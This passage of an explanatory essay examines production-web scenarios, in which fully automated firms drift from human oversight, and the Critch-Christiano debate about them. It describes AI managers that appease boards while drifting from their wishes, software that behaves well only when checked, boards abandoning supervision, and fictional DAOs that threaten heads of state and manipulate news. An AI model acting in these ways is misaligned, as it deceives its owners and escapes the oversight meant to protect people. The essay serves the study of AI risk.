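# Production-web scenarios: automated firms consuming the resources humans depend on

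## Background: automated firms and disasters with no single cause

A production web is a group of fully automated companies that supply all of one another's needs and can run without human workers, managers or customers. None exists today. In a production-web scenario, such companies come to trade mainly with one another, each pursuing its own measure of success. Together they take or ruin the land, water, air and energy that people need, although no company or AI system set out to harm anyone. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described the scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), an essay of short stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell retold it in *TASRA* (2023) as part of a classification of the ways AI could harm a whole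 society.

### Fully automated firms

In a fully automated firm, software and robots make all the decisions and carry them out, even if people still own the company. Automating the decisions and automating the physical work are separate problems, and the company Andon Labs has made some progress on the first. Fortune (2026) described its shops and cafés, which have no human decision-makers. A lead AI agent does the work of a chief executive, and other agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. But when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and hired a person, because the software could not do the physical work. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the coming decades, automation arrives in the same order. Firms lose nearly all their human managers but keep a human board and some manual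 staff, and many let those staff go only when cheap general-purpose robots appear in the late 2030s.

Office work passes to machines in stages too. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. They looked at research inside the leading AI companies, where machines now do most of the work itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges. Human review is declining. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decisions are passing to machines more slowly. People still set the overall direction and make the consequential choices, such as whether to release a model, though the share of research and development that Claude "leads" at Anthropic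 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. These companies are probably the keenest to automate and the best placed to do it, so the figures are a poor guide to how far a quarry or building company has automated.

### Owning a firm and controlling it

Someone whose pension is invested in an index fund owns a small part of several hundred companies but controls none of them. Corporate law encourages this separation of ownership and control because managers with discretion can respond to events the owners did not foresee. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) asks what happens to ownership when the manager is a program. The example is an email newsletter run by a program that collects articles from the web, sorts them, mails them to subscribers, takes payments and adjusts the selection to what subscribers read. The newsletter would keep coming out even if the record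 of who owned it disappeared.

A company can drift the same way even when its owner is well known. Fagan imagines a tax-preparation firm whose software rereads the tax code and revises its own advice. At first the directors have to judge whether human specialists should check the revisions. Once the software is better than the specialists, Fagan expects that directors could meet their legal duty with very little effort, for instance by making sure the firm runs the latest version. People already rely on spreadsheets without checking the sums by hand. The shareholders would still own the firm, but hardly anyone would be directing it.

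That is a forecast. Fagan notes that no corporation today does away with managers' discretion, because too much of what happens to a business is unforeseeable. The law is also an obstacle. Delaware, where a great many American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Fagan thinks the law probably forbids companies without human managers, but sees a possible loophole in the limited liability company. A founder could write an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever a given program specifies, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no members. The law may also change. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state was considering a law that would allow AI agents to manage companies. By contrast, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues against legal personhood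 for AI and for keeping natural persons in control.

The scenario can happen without anyone losing legal ownership. In Critch's version, the automated companies still have boards, but their members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

### Many actors and no culprit

Discussions of catastrophic AI often centre on a takeover by a single system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a version in which an AI with its own aims, perhaps after hiding them for a while, acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many competing actors produce together while none is in overall control. Unlike a takeover by one system, it has no culprit and no moment when somebody might have stopped it.

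The 2010 "flash crash", which Critch and Russell cite, is a small example of a disaster with no single cause. Trading programs from various companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, and no one in particular was to blame. The crash is good evidence that harm can occur without a culprit, but it is no evidence that such harm can become permanent, because people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage.

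Multipolar scenarios can unfold quickly. One of Critch's production-web stories takes years, but in another, software-only organisations overrun the economy in little more than a year. Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition. Kulveit and colleagues use the term for humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, as AI replaces human participation in each. The term also covers more outcomes than the production web does. People might keep comfortable incomes but lose their say in what the economy is for. In a harsher version, which is close to the production web, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable.

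### The walk to the restaurant

Critch explains why many separate actors would end up at the same bad outcome with the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, which reaches the same outcome whichever actors carry out its steps. An everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the person in front navigates, and it hardly matters who that is or how often it changes. To stop one person from going to the restaurant, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of dinner than to separate that person from the group.

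Competitive pressure drives the production web. Firms that produce faster and more cheaply grow, and the others shrink or close. The outcome is the same whether software replaces the managers or the engineers first, and whether banks automate themselves or companies stop using banks. Critch compares the pressure to a control loop, like the one a thermostat uses to return a room to its set temperature.

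Pistillo and colleagues give a reason to expect the pressure to replace people to rise as automation proceeds, which is that a process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and machines cut nine of them to almost nothing, leaving one hour of human work. Saving half an hour would have made the original job about 5% faster, but it now doubles the job's speed. Keeping the last people in the process therefore slows it the most, and Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The arithmetic is sound, but it matters only where speed wins business, and some customers pay for a person to take their time and check.

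Critch offers two explanations of how automated firms could cause human extinction. In the first, many actors played a significant part and none was chiefly responsible. In the second, competitive pressure to produce took control of the world away from people and later drove them extinct. The explanations are compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of a human body, but they point to different remedies. The first suggests trying to give every AI system and company a strong preference against marginalising people. The second suggests trying to reduce the competitive pressure and make dealings between firms more cooperative. Critch wants both, and concedes that researchers still have to clarify what level of competitive pressure would be tolerable. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to shape the concept, puts the second explanation in terms closer to economics. He suggests asking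 whether the market has monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the regulators are open to capture and whether there are unions, before asking what any particular firm might do.

The restaurant example makes the idea clear, but perhaps a little too easy to accept. The walkers arrive because they all want dinner, whereas the threat of going out of business can push companies toward an outcome they may not want. That threat is much stronger in some industries than in others. Critch acknowledges that competition over safety has sometimes raised standards, and that some robust processes protect people.

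### Obedient machines and shared resources

An AI system is aligned with its owner if it tries to do what the person or board it works for wants. This definition follows the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Alignment in this sense depends on motive, so an assistant that buys apples because it believes its owner likes them is aligned even if the owner prefers oranges. An aligned assistant can also overlook a bad side effect. Being aligned is narrower than being good for humanity because only the operator's wishes count, and an aligned assistant can serve an owner who does not care how others are affected.

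AIs that do what their owners want can still leave every owner worse off when the owners share a resource. Suppose ten households share a well, and each has an obedient AI looking after its garden. Daily watering is worth $100 a year to a household but does $200 of damage to the well, which all ten households bear equally. Each AI waters because doing so gains its own household $100 and costs it only $20. When all ten water, each household gains $100 and loses $200, leaving it $100 worse off than if no one had watered.

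This is a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each user gets all the benefit of their own use but bears only part of the harm. Critch and Russell place the production web under this heading. They also give a milder example, in which a bot persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. One person gets a pleasant walk, but a million copies of the bot persuading a million people would ruin the park. Researchers disagree about whether capable assistants would foresee such problems and get their owners to reach an agreement.

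Human-critical resources are things people need to live and machines can largely do without, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air. Warehouse robots, for example, could keep stacking shelves in air with too little oxygen for a person to survive. Herders who ruin a shared pasture lose their own cattle, which gives them some reason to stop. A company with no people in it can ruin the air without losing money, so it lacks that reason. Machines do use land to stand on and water for cooling, so they could take over a farm even though they don't need its soil. People and machines both depend on energy, and they would compete for it by how much they could pay.

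### Evidence about something that has not happened

All the evidence on production webs is indirect, because every economy on record has depended on people and the economy in the scenario would not. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received around 60% of US national output for more than a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. They argue that economies serve people tolerably well because economies have needed people, and that this dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen an economy without it.

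Stories and analogies can show that a chain of events is coherent and make its assumptions explicit. Critch and Russell mention colonies that outgrew and fought their home countries, ants that can digest only what their acacia tree feeds them and so end up guarding it, and an oil industry that people built and now struggle to regulate. Such cases make it conceivable that a creation could escape its makers' control, but they don't show how likely that is. The oil industry also differs from the firms in the scenario because it still depends on people to run it and buy its products.

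*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate how many years remain before institutions' loss of capacity becomes irreversible. It assumes that capacity erodes by 8% a year, a rate taken from studies of knowledge lost in outsourcing and of skills lost by people who rely on AI. It also tests rates from 3% to 15%. Taken alone, a 3% yearly loss halves capacity in about 23 years, and a 15% loss does so in a little over four. Because its estimates depend so heavily on the assumed numbers, a model like this is much more useful for learning what would speed up or slow down the process than for predicting when the loss will become irreversible.

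Physical estimates are more reliable. They can establish how much energy, land and water a machine economy of a given size would need, which can rule out some versions of the scenario, but they cannot show that anyone would build one. Experiments with AI-run shops and simulated markets show how today's agents behave without close supervision. However, the shops still have human customers, and newer agents soon replace the ones tested.

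Observing the present reveals trends, but usually in something related to the subject of interest rather than the subject itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs in real conversations that people were ceding their judgement to chatbots. Among the factors that make this more likely, user vulnerability rose fastest, with moderate cases reaching about 4% of interactions by November 2025. This finding is about individuals and may not apply to how companies hand over control.

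Governments had a mixed record of regulating earlier industries whose harm was spread thinly over many people. Critch and Russell point out that oil and tobacco companies fended off regulation for a long time. They also cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which guards against dangers such as traces of lead in food that are too small for any one person to notice. Those governments relied on taxes from their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

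## The stories step by step and the assumptions they need

Critch published the first production-web stories on 31 March 2021. The four stories have different beginnings and the same ending. The main version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* starts with the automation of management.

### From management software to extinction

A new algorithm lets software both understand language and make plans. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which analyze a company's cash flow, workflows, messages and staff relations, and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistants can also manage staff directly and settle quarrels. The lead agent at Andon Labs' café, which interviewed and hired a barista, is an early example.

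The assistants spread through nearly every industry and take over management jobs at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies that leave most decisions to people fall behind. The most automated companies are attractive partners for one another because they respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively. A small economy forms among companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, whose robots can build almost anything, given raw materials, a site, electricity and a few starting 3D printers. Together these companies can now supply everything they need, so they form a production web. One of them develops an "engineer assistant" that writes software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the employees, who leave with generous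 retirement packages.

So far people have done well, since goods are cheap and plentiful. Each company seems to maximise production in its own industry, but nobody can confirm this. Its actual objective is encoded in a huge set of numerical parameters, which developers adjusted until the software ran businesses well, and nobody can work out the objective from those numbers. The companies also find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, leaving auditors without a paper trail. Worried directors can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them happy. The courts are no help either, because American courts judge antitrust cases mainly by whether a company harms consumers, and these companies sell consumers plenty of goods at very low prices.

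Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are everywhere, well defended and necessary for daily life, so nobody can stop them. The companies no longer need to keep people happy, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out or become unusable, and humanity dies out. Critch describes the depletion in one sentence and doesn't say which industries use up which resources, or how fast.

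### Changing the order of events

In another version, engineering is automated first. Engineers hand their projects to a coding assistant, and companies that are slow to automate their software development fall behind. Companies still have to negotiate deals, so some use the coding assistant to write software that negotiates for them. Management is automated last, when one firm builds a program that decides what to make next and instructs the coding programs. AI companies have so far followed this order more closely, automating most of their coding before their consequential decisions.

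Critch wrote another version of the main story in which banks and governments try to keep up, since readers might object that they could. Some banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, while regulators demand frequent reports on what the companies spend, why, and how society benefits. Then some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments see no way to carry it out short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

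The fast version takes about two years and begins with decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which are run by software without managers. On day 1 a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and, to promote it, gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build DAOs that look for profitable deals online, arrange them by email and take a cut. Five DAOs exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. One sets up anonymous news sites, and soon such sites are leaking true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150 DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, and within six months they are paying mining, construction and robotics firms to build them fortified facilities.

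One rich DAO then buys control of many large property companies and gives away solar-powered houses, at first 10,000 a day and about 100,000 a day by month 12. Robotic farms provide free food. Falling house prices might lead homeowners to press for regulation, so many of them receive cars and yachts. Early in the second year, a DAO brokers worldwide nuclear disarmament, and armed drones visit some heads of state to pressure them to agree. Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, dividing the planet into sectors to avoid fighting one another. As in the other stories, this depletes the resources humans depend on.

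This version is hard to reconcile with the idea of a catastrophe that nobody intended. Organisations that threaten heads of state and select the world's news are carrying out something close to a takeover, even if there are several of them and none wants people to die.

### The 2023 and 2025 versions

Critch and Russell kept the outline and filled in some gaps. In their version, the management software learns a blend of objectives by imitating human business leaders: profitability, size, market share and social status. Freight and logistics companies join the loop. Some firms keep their human workers on principle, but they cannot match their automated rivals' prices and soon fall behind.

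The story has four steps. First, AI spreads while it is helping its users. Second, competition pushes institutions to hand over control, because automation speeds up their own work and automated companies can close deals with one another faster. Third, people fail to agree on when and how much to slow down. Fourth, once the automated companies form a closed loop of trade, they have no commercial reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

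Two comparisons from biology support different parts of this argument. An algal bloom lives on sunlight and materials in the surrounding sea, needs nothing from people, and sometimes releases toxins that harm swimmers. It shows that a system of production can run without people and injure them as a side effect. The second comparison is with ants that guard the acacia tree they depend on. People who could live only on what automated companies supplied would likewise have a reason to protect those companies, even as the harm grew. The algae comparison is less close than the ant comparison, because a bloom never had customers or owners to lose.

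Critch and Russell also leave the ending open. As the resources humans depend on run down at an alarming rate, people have to decide when and how to physically stop the production web. At best, they coordinate a shutdown and then live through decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, possibly with famine. At worst, they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

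*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) begins with machines already in use, including self-driving tractors, warehouse robots and high-speed trading programs. Companies automate one department at a time. Until robots can do a job, algorithms hire people for it through gig-work apps and send instructions to their phones, such as which boxes to move to which loading dock.

Grey and Segerie's example of a steel company best explains why automated firms would cluster. The company's purchasing software requests iron ore quotes from hundreds of suppliers. Most have sales teams that take hours or days to prepare a quote, while a few have software that replies in seconds. Delays cost money, so within months the steel company buys only from automated suppliers, though nobody planned to exclude the others. Grey and Segerie also drop the assumption that the machines' reasoning is unreadable.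 In their story, the law requires AI systems to write it out, but the managers are still reviewing the first batch of orders when hundreds more have gone through.

Several governments in this version tax heavily and redistribute the money, and people are comfortable enough not to revolt. Countries that require human oversight lose companies to countries that do not, and treaties fail because any country that cheats gains an advantage. Grey and Segerie end the story when shutting down the automated systems would cause immediate collapse, since those systems run the electricity, water and food supply. They see either a sudden disaster or a slow decline from there, and their account does not include resource depletion.

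### Earlier versions of the idea

Critch notes that the self-multiplying factories of the fast version strongly resemble those in Philip K. Dick's 1955 short story "Autofac". Several of Critch's colleagues were also reminded of "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In it, Alexander asks who keeps a system going when everyone hates it, and answers with the name of the god Moloch rather than identifying a culprit. Critch says the essay does not directly mention AI.

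The closest precursor is another essay by Alexander, *Ascended Economy?* (2016), published on Slate Star Codex. It describes a company that makes electric car batteries. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to soccer. Then an algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and a business program replaces the chief executive, each time for good commercial reasons. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company changes this way, the economy can keep growing and even reach other planets without serving any purpose outside itself.

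Alexander also saw a difficulty with this. One company could turn steel into mining robots while another used mining robots to produce steel, and the two could trade with each other forever. But the first companies sold things to people, the next ones sold things to those companies, and so on, so every company exists to meet some human demand, however indirectly. Nobody demands a closed loop, so nobody would pay to create one. Alexander concludes that loops should form only by accident, possibly through gradual drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from its final customers, and each layer slightly misses what the next one wants, the mine could end up doing something no customer has any use for.

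People should likewise remain the "stockholders of last resort", in Alexander's phrase, because a chain of companies that own companies has to end with a person. Alexander did not expect an ascended economy to happen, because he predicted that superintelligent AI would transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

### Seven assumptions

The extinction ending depends on seven assumptions. The table pairs each with a passage that relies on it. The quotations come from Critch's main story, except for the one on slower firms, which is from Critch and Russell, and the one on losing claims, which is from the fast version.

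| Assumption | Passage that relies on it |
|---|---|
| Full automation | "all of the human workers at most of the production web companies are replaced" |
| Elimination of slower firms | "almost all companies either fail and shut down or become fully automated" |
| A closed loop of supply | "can operate with no input from companies outside the web" |
| Proceeds that stop reaching people | "less and less of their activities end up benefiting humanity" |
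| Growth large enough to strain human-critical resources | "gradually become depleted or destroyed" |
| People losing their claims on those resources | "purchase controlling shares in many major real estate companies" |
| No intervention in time | "we are unable to stop them from operating" |

The text gives the least support for the step where people lose their claims to resources. The slow versions end with the farmland and water gone, though nobody in them sells a farm or loses a lawsuit over a river.

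### Taking the assumptions away

If machines cannot do every necessary job, the companies go on needing people. The technicians who repair the power grid earn wages and can threaten to strike, and their employer loses money if bad water makes them ill. The likely result is a very productive economy that may still treat many people badly, as in Grey and Segerie's gig-work stage. However, the companies' need for workers protects only the people they need. Companies that depended on ten thousand technicians would have a reason to keep them healthy, but could do so in a fenced-off area without protecting anyone outside it.

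The survival of slower firms would make less difference. People could buy from human-run farms, clinics and banks instead, so shutting down the production web would do much less harm. But these businesses would still depend on some of the same resources as the automated firms, as when a family farm draws water from the same river as an automated mine upstream.

It is also doubtful that slower firms would disappear. A reviewer of Critch's essay, who assigns it to everyone they mentor on AI alignment, objects that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies, especially big ones, can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. The reviewer expects that more work on the scenarios could fix most of these problems. The objection seems strong against the speed of the stories, since a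 utility with a local monopoly can ignore a faster rival for decades, but weaker against their outcome. A production web needs only enough automated firms to supply one another, and a slower transition would help people only if they used the extra time.

Without a closed loop, the companies have to keep buying from human-run firms or selling to people, so they must offer people something worth having. Speed explains why an automated steel company would buy from an automated mine, but it doesn't explain who buys the steel. If the steel goes into houses and cars for people, the whole chain still depends on human customers, however few people work in it. Even companies that could manage without those customers would still have a reason to sell to them. The loop closes in practice only if sales to people become unimportant, perhaps because selling to other machines earns more or because of the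 drift that Alexander describes.

People without jobs can still have money to spend if they own shares, or if governments tax the companies and hand out the revenue. As long as the proceeds reach people, there are paying customers for food and clean water. The result is a rich society with little work and perhaps little control over its own economy. Alexander thinks giving every citizen a few shares would be really good, at least temporarily. If the proceeds reached only a few owners, everyone else would depend on those owners' generosity. Critch never explains how the dividends would stop, and Paul Christiano has objected that managers aligned with their shareholders would keep paying them.

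A web could also close its loop and then stay small, or build mainly in deserts. People would lose their place in that part of the economy and possibly their political influence, but they could still farm and drink the water. This would be gradual disempowerment without extinction. Only the fast version includes a growth rate, with each existing factory producing five new ones a day. Whether that is possible depends on energy and materials. Critch gives no figures for output or land use in the slow versions.

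*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reply to *Ascended Economy?*, points out that the steel and mining-robot companies can multiply without permission only if they own the iron ore or nobody does. If people own the mines, they decide whether the companies get the ore. If robots could somehow multiply using only what they legally own, the problem, according to the reply, would be badly defined property rights.

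If people can enforce their property claims, the companies either stop expanding where other people's property begins or pay rent that the owners can live on. But owners can also sell, and in the fast version a DAO buys the property companies. Each seller may be pleased with the price even though everybody is left with less land for growing food. Air is harder to protect through property rights because it has no owner who could refuse to sell it. Keeping it breathable requires a government that enforces pollution limits.

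Income and property can partly substitute for each other, because people can either buy food or grow it on their own land. For food and water, the extinction ending therefore requires both protections to fail. For air, a failure of public control could be enough, because people could buy little protection beyond a sealed house.

The assumption that nobody intervenes in time differs from the others because so much depends on when people act. An early shutdown, while human-run firms can still take over the work, might do little harm beyond some lost growth. A late one leads to the dislocation and possible famine that Critch and Russell describe as their best case. People try to regulate or resist the companies in every version, but the obstacle is a missing paper trail in one, the prospect of civil war in another, then free houses and favourable news, then countries that cheat on treaties.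 This may mean that there are many obstacles, or that the authors had to work hard to keep governments from stopping the companies. Carl Shulman, another critic of the stories, argues that governments with honest AI advisers would see the danger coming.

Alexander describes a ride-hailing company that a government could hardly close. The company is a program that takes payment in Bitcoin, keeps a little of each fare, and uses the money to pay anyone who lends it computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but to end the service they would have to arrest every driver and passenger. A production web would be easier to find because it needs mines, factories and power lines, which stay in one place, though in Critch's stories they are well defended.

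### What a story can establish

The early steps of the production-web stories, in which companies hand their work to machines for ordinary commercial reasons, are largely coherent. The stories give less detail about how the proceeds stop reaching people and how the resources people depend on run out.

Even a coherent path can be unlikely. Suppose each of the seven assumptions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all seven hold is then 0.8^7, or about 21%. With 95% for each it is about 70%, and with 50% it is less than 1%. The stories give no reason to prefer one of these figures. Detail can also mislead, because it makes a story more vivid while adding more things that have to happen as described.

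Critch's variations partly answer this. If many routes lead to the same outcome, their probabilities add up, and an error in any one detail matters little. That reasoning works well for details such as whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. But the variations mostly change the early steps, and all four versions from 2021 end with the same sentence about depletion. They make the spread of automation look hard to avoid without making the depletion any more probable.

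Expert estimates do not settle how likely the production-web scenario is. As Grey and Segerie explain, there is no standard method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and there are no past cases to base an estimate on. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 14.4%, and they list individual estimates from zero to 99.9%. People define the catastrophe differently and often give no time frame. The figures also cover every way AI might cause a catastrophe, so none of them is an estimate for production webs.

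## The dispute over whether AI managers that obey their owners would prevent it

In the production-web stories, boards buy management software to make money for shareholders and end up with companies that benefit nobody. In 2021, several AI researchers commenting on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* asked how that could happen, and Critch answered them at length. Christiano was the most persistent critic.

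The argument was partly about what new researchers should study. If AI managers that obey their owners would prevent the scenario, then making AI obedient is most of the solution. Critch expected companies to work hard on obedience anyway, because they want products that follow instructions. Critch thought new researchers could do more good by studying how companies and countries with powerful AI could strike bargains with one another.

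### The missing dividends

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the stories described ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants and DAOs do not pursue their owners' goals. That would be a problem even if there were only one such system. Kosoy accepted that AI systems that do obey different owners could still harm one another, as in a tragedy of the commons, but argued that the owners could ask those systems to design more cooperative successors. Even an uncooperative AI would have some reason to change itself if it saw a small chance that its rivals would do the same.

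Christiano asked which decision goes wrong. A mining company whose software truly aims to benefit its shareholders would automate completely, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any rival. Competition may force it to do all this, but doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, the shareholders would want them, and the company would work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. If rivalry were pushing every company toward disaster, an aligned chief executive would explain the problem to the board.

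Another commenter questioned whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. Companies usually aim to raise their share price, which could double while their shareholders' drinking water got worse. Software that pursued the share price regardless of such harm would be following a common business rule, but it would not be aligned with the shareholders in Christiano's sense.

### Boards that stop checking

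Critch answered that the boards themselves give up supervision. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch notes that antitrust law is one obstacle to such agreements.

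Suppose two rival companies each earn their owners $10 million a year while their boards hold weekly check-ins. A company that drops the check-ins becomes faster and takes $5 million a year from its rival, but its unsupervised software drifts away from what the owners want, which costs them $3 million a year. If one company drops the check-ins, it earns $12 million and its rival earns $5 million. If both do, neither gains on the other and each earns $7 million. Each company earns more by dropping the check-ins, whatever its rival does, but when both drop them, both earn less than if they had kept them.

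This trap exists only because of the $3 million of drift. If the software served its owners just as well unsupervised, both boards could stop meeting and still earn $10 million. Christiano's reply was roughly this. Standard examples of misalignment include an AI that keeps a board content with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants, and one that behaves well only when somebody can check. Christiano agreed that an aligned AI would not automatically be good at bargaining with other companies.

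Christiano also saw a tension in Critch's position, because if companies have such strong incentives to make AI obedient, it would be strange for their own shareholders to lose everything to it. Critch replied that AI only has to be reliable enough for a company to gain by deploying it. That threshold could be well below the reliability humanity needs to survive.

Christiano seems right about the definition, since a manager that lets its board run out of air is not trying to do what the board wants. But the definition doesn't make Critch's outcome less likely, because companies might deploy AI that can beat a rival this year but isn't good enough to run unsupervised for twenty years.

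One reader suggested that the two disagree about how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned, and it makes sense to blame the competition that stopped the team from correcting it. If a correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the main problem is the AI. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives reasons to expect check-ins to get harder. AI systems will have seen far more data about their own domains than any person has, they will think quickly, and there will be very many of them. People now have to understand a business fairly well to deploy AI in it, but AI could take over deployment too.

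### Whether small errors multiply

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10^-44, which is effectively zero. If alignment works like this, software that is 99.99% faithful to its owners could eventually stop reflecting their wishes at all.

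Errors multiply only when each step starts from the flawed result of the one before, as when somebody photocopies a photocopy. If a million copies were all made directly from the same original, each would be 99.99% faithful, and so would the stack as a whole. Many business decisions are independent in the same way. An AI that misprices each of a million separate deliveries by about 0.01% costs its owners about 0.01% of their total value.

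Other decisions do build on one another, as when one version of the management software trains the next. Even then, errors that are as likely to help the owners as to hurt them would mostly cancel out. After a million such errors, each of one part in ten thousand, the typical drift would be about 10%. The near-zero result requires errors that mostly push in the same direction. Critch has a reason to expect such errors, because competition makes a mistake that speeds up production more likely to survive than one that slows it down.

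Corrections matter even more, because if someone restores the software to the owners' original wishes after every thousand steps, its fidelity never falls below about 90%, however long it runs. The boards in Critch's scenario have given up this kind of correction. Christiano would add that an aligned AI looks for its own mistakes and asks about them, so it does not need a weekly meeting to keep doing what its owners want.

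The figure of 0.9999 could also be the chance that a decision avoids an irreversible disaster. A million independent decisions would then cause a hundred disasters on average, and the chance of none would again be about 4 × 10^-44. This is a good reason to demand very high reliability where one mistake could be fatal, such as in the control of weapons. The reasoning applies less to farmland and rivers, which take many decisions and many years to ruin in the slow stories.

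### What it costs to look after people

Critch also argued that organisations that plan only to acquire more resources tend to beat organisations that care about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. The latter spend money on people that they could have invested. Christiano replied that this disadvantage is real but works very slowly. He said that if the average saver invests 99% of income and one person invests 95%, that person's share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

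That overstates the loss if wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, the wealth of the person saving 95% grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share of the world falls by about 31%. To lose half their share, they would have to save only about 91.5%, or the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold. The correction strengthens Christiano's case, because someone who spends 5% of their income while everyone else spends 1% keeps more than two-thirds of their share.

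The example assumes that people save nearly everything. Someone who saved 50% while the average was 99% would grow about 105 times richer and still lose 99% of their share. The 105-fold gain determines how much they can buy of goods that factories can multiply, such as clothes and medicines. But the supply of farmland barely grows, and its price depends on what other bidders can pay. A person with 1% of their former share might be able to buy far more clothes than before and still be unable to buy a field. People with no savings would not gain any wealth from compounding.

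Christiano expected the cost of keeping people safe and comfortable to be a tiny part of a vastly larger economy, so saving 95% would not be hard. Taxes also move far more money from high savers to low savers than low savers lose through this effect. Countries with low taxes might win out over the rest, but Christiano thought this would happen even more slowly, and that war was a much greater threat to people's property. Critch agreed that supporting humans costs little in the long run but worried about the early years, when a slight edge might decide who dominates. Formal growth models examine what happens when the owners of machines reinvest almost everything, but Christiano's rough calculation is enough to show that a small difference in saving would take a very long time to dispossess anyone.

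### Cooperation among producers

Critch then proposed a different advantage, which is that groups focused on production can cooperate more easily. In his scenario, two rival cultures both want to preserve human values. A group devoted to efficient production grows up inside each one, and the culture's leaders tolerate it because it helps them keep pace with the other culture. The two groups have similar and simple aims, so they cooperate more easily than their parent cultures do, and together they come to dominate both. Critch was drawing on the writer Wei Dai's suggestion that groups whose members share the same values can coordinate better than groups whose members don't.

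Christiano tested this claim with an imaginary widget industry in the United States and another in China. The claim implies that the two industries cooperate to make more widgets, and that they cooperate better than the two countries do. They might, for example, share what they know about making widgets. But an American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, and companies that sold their methods for a good price would overtake it. The United States would also want its companies to sell at a good price. Christiano asked for a concrete form of cooperation that competition would reward and that would let the industries overwhelm the countries.

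Critch's example was a pair of monopolies that agree to charge each other less. If a steel company and a power company each add a large markup to what they sell each other, both produce less than they could, and a mutual discount can raise both companies' profits. But the companies don't need a shared commitment to production to make this agreement. A steel company that cared only about its shareholders' welfare would also sign it, so the example doesn't show that companies gain an advantage when they stop caring about people.

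A better argument for Critch's side is that some goals are easier to put in a contract than others. Critch expected bargains over simple objectives such as production to succeed while bargains over complicated ones such as safeguarding human values failed. Two companies can agree on 10,000 tonnes of steel and count the deliveries, whereas an agreement to respect human dignity would take years to negotiate. But farmland, drinking water and oxygen, the resources that run out in the stories, are not hard to measure. A limit on how much water a factory takes from a river is about as easy to write down as an order for steel. Companies might still refuse such a limit or cheat on it, but those are ordinary enforcement problems.

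### Honest advisers and strong governments

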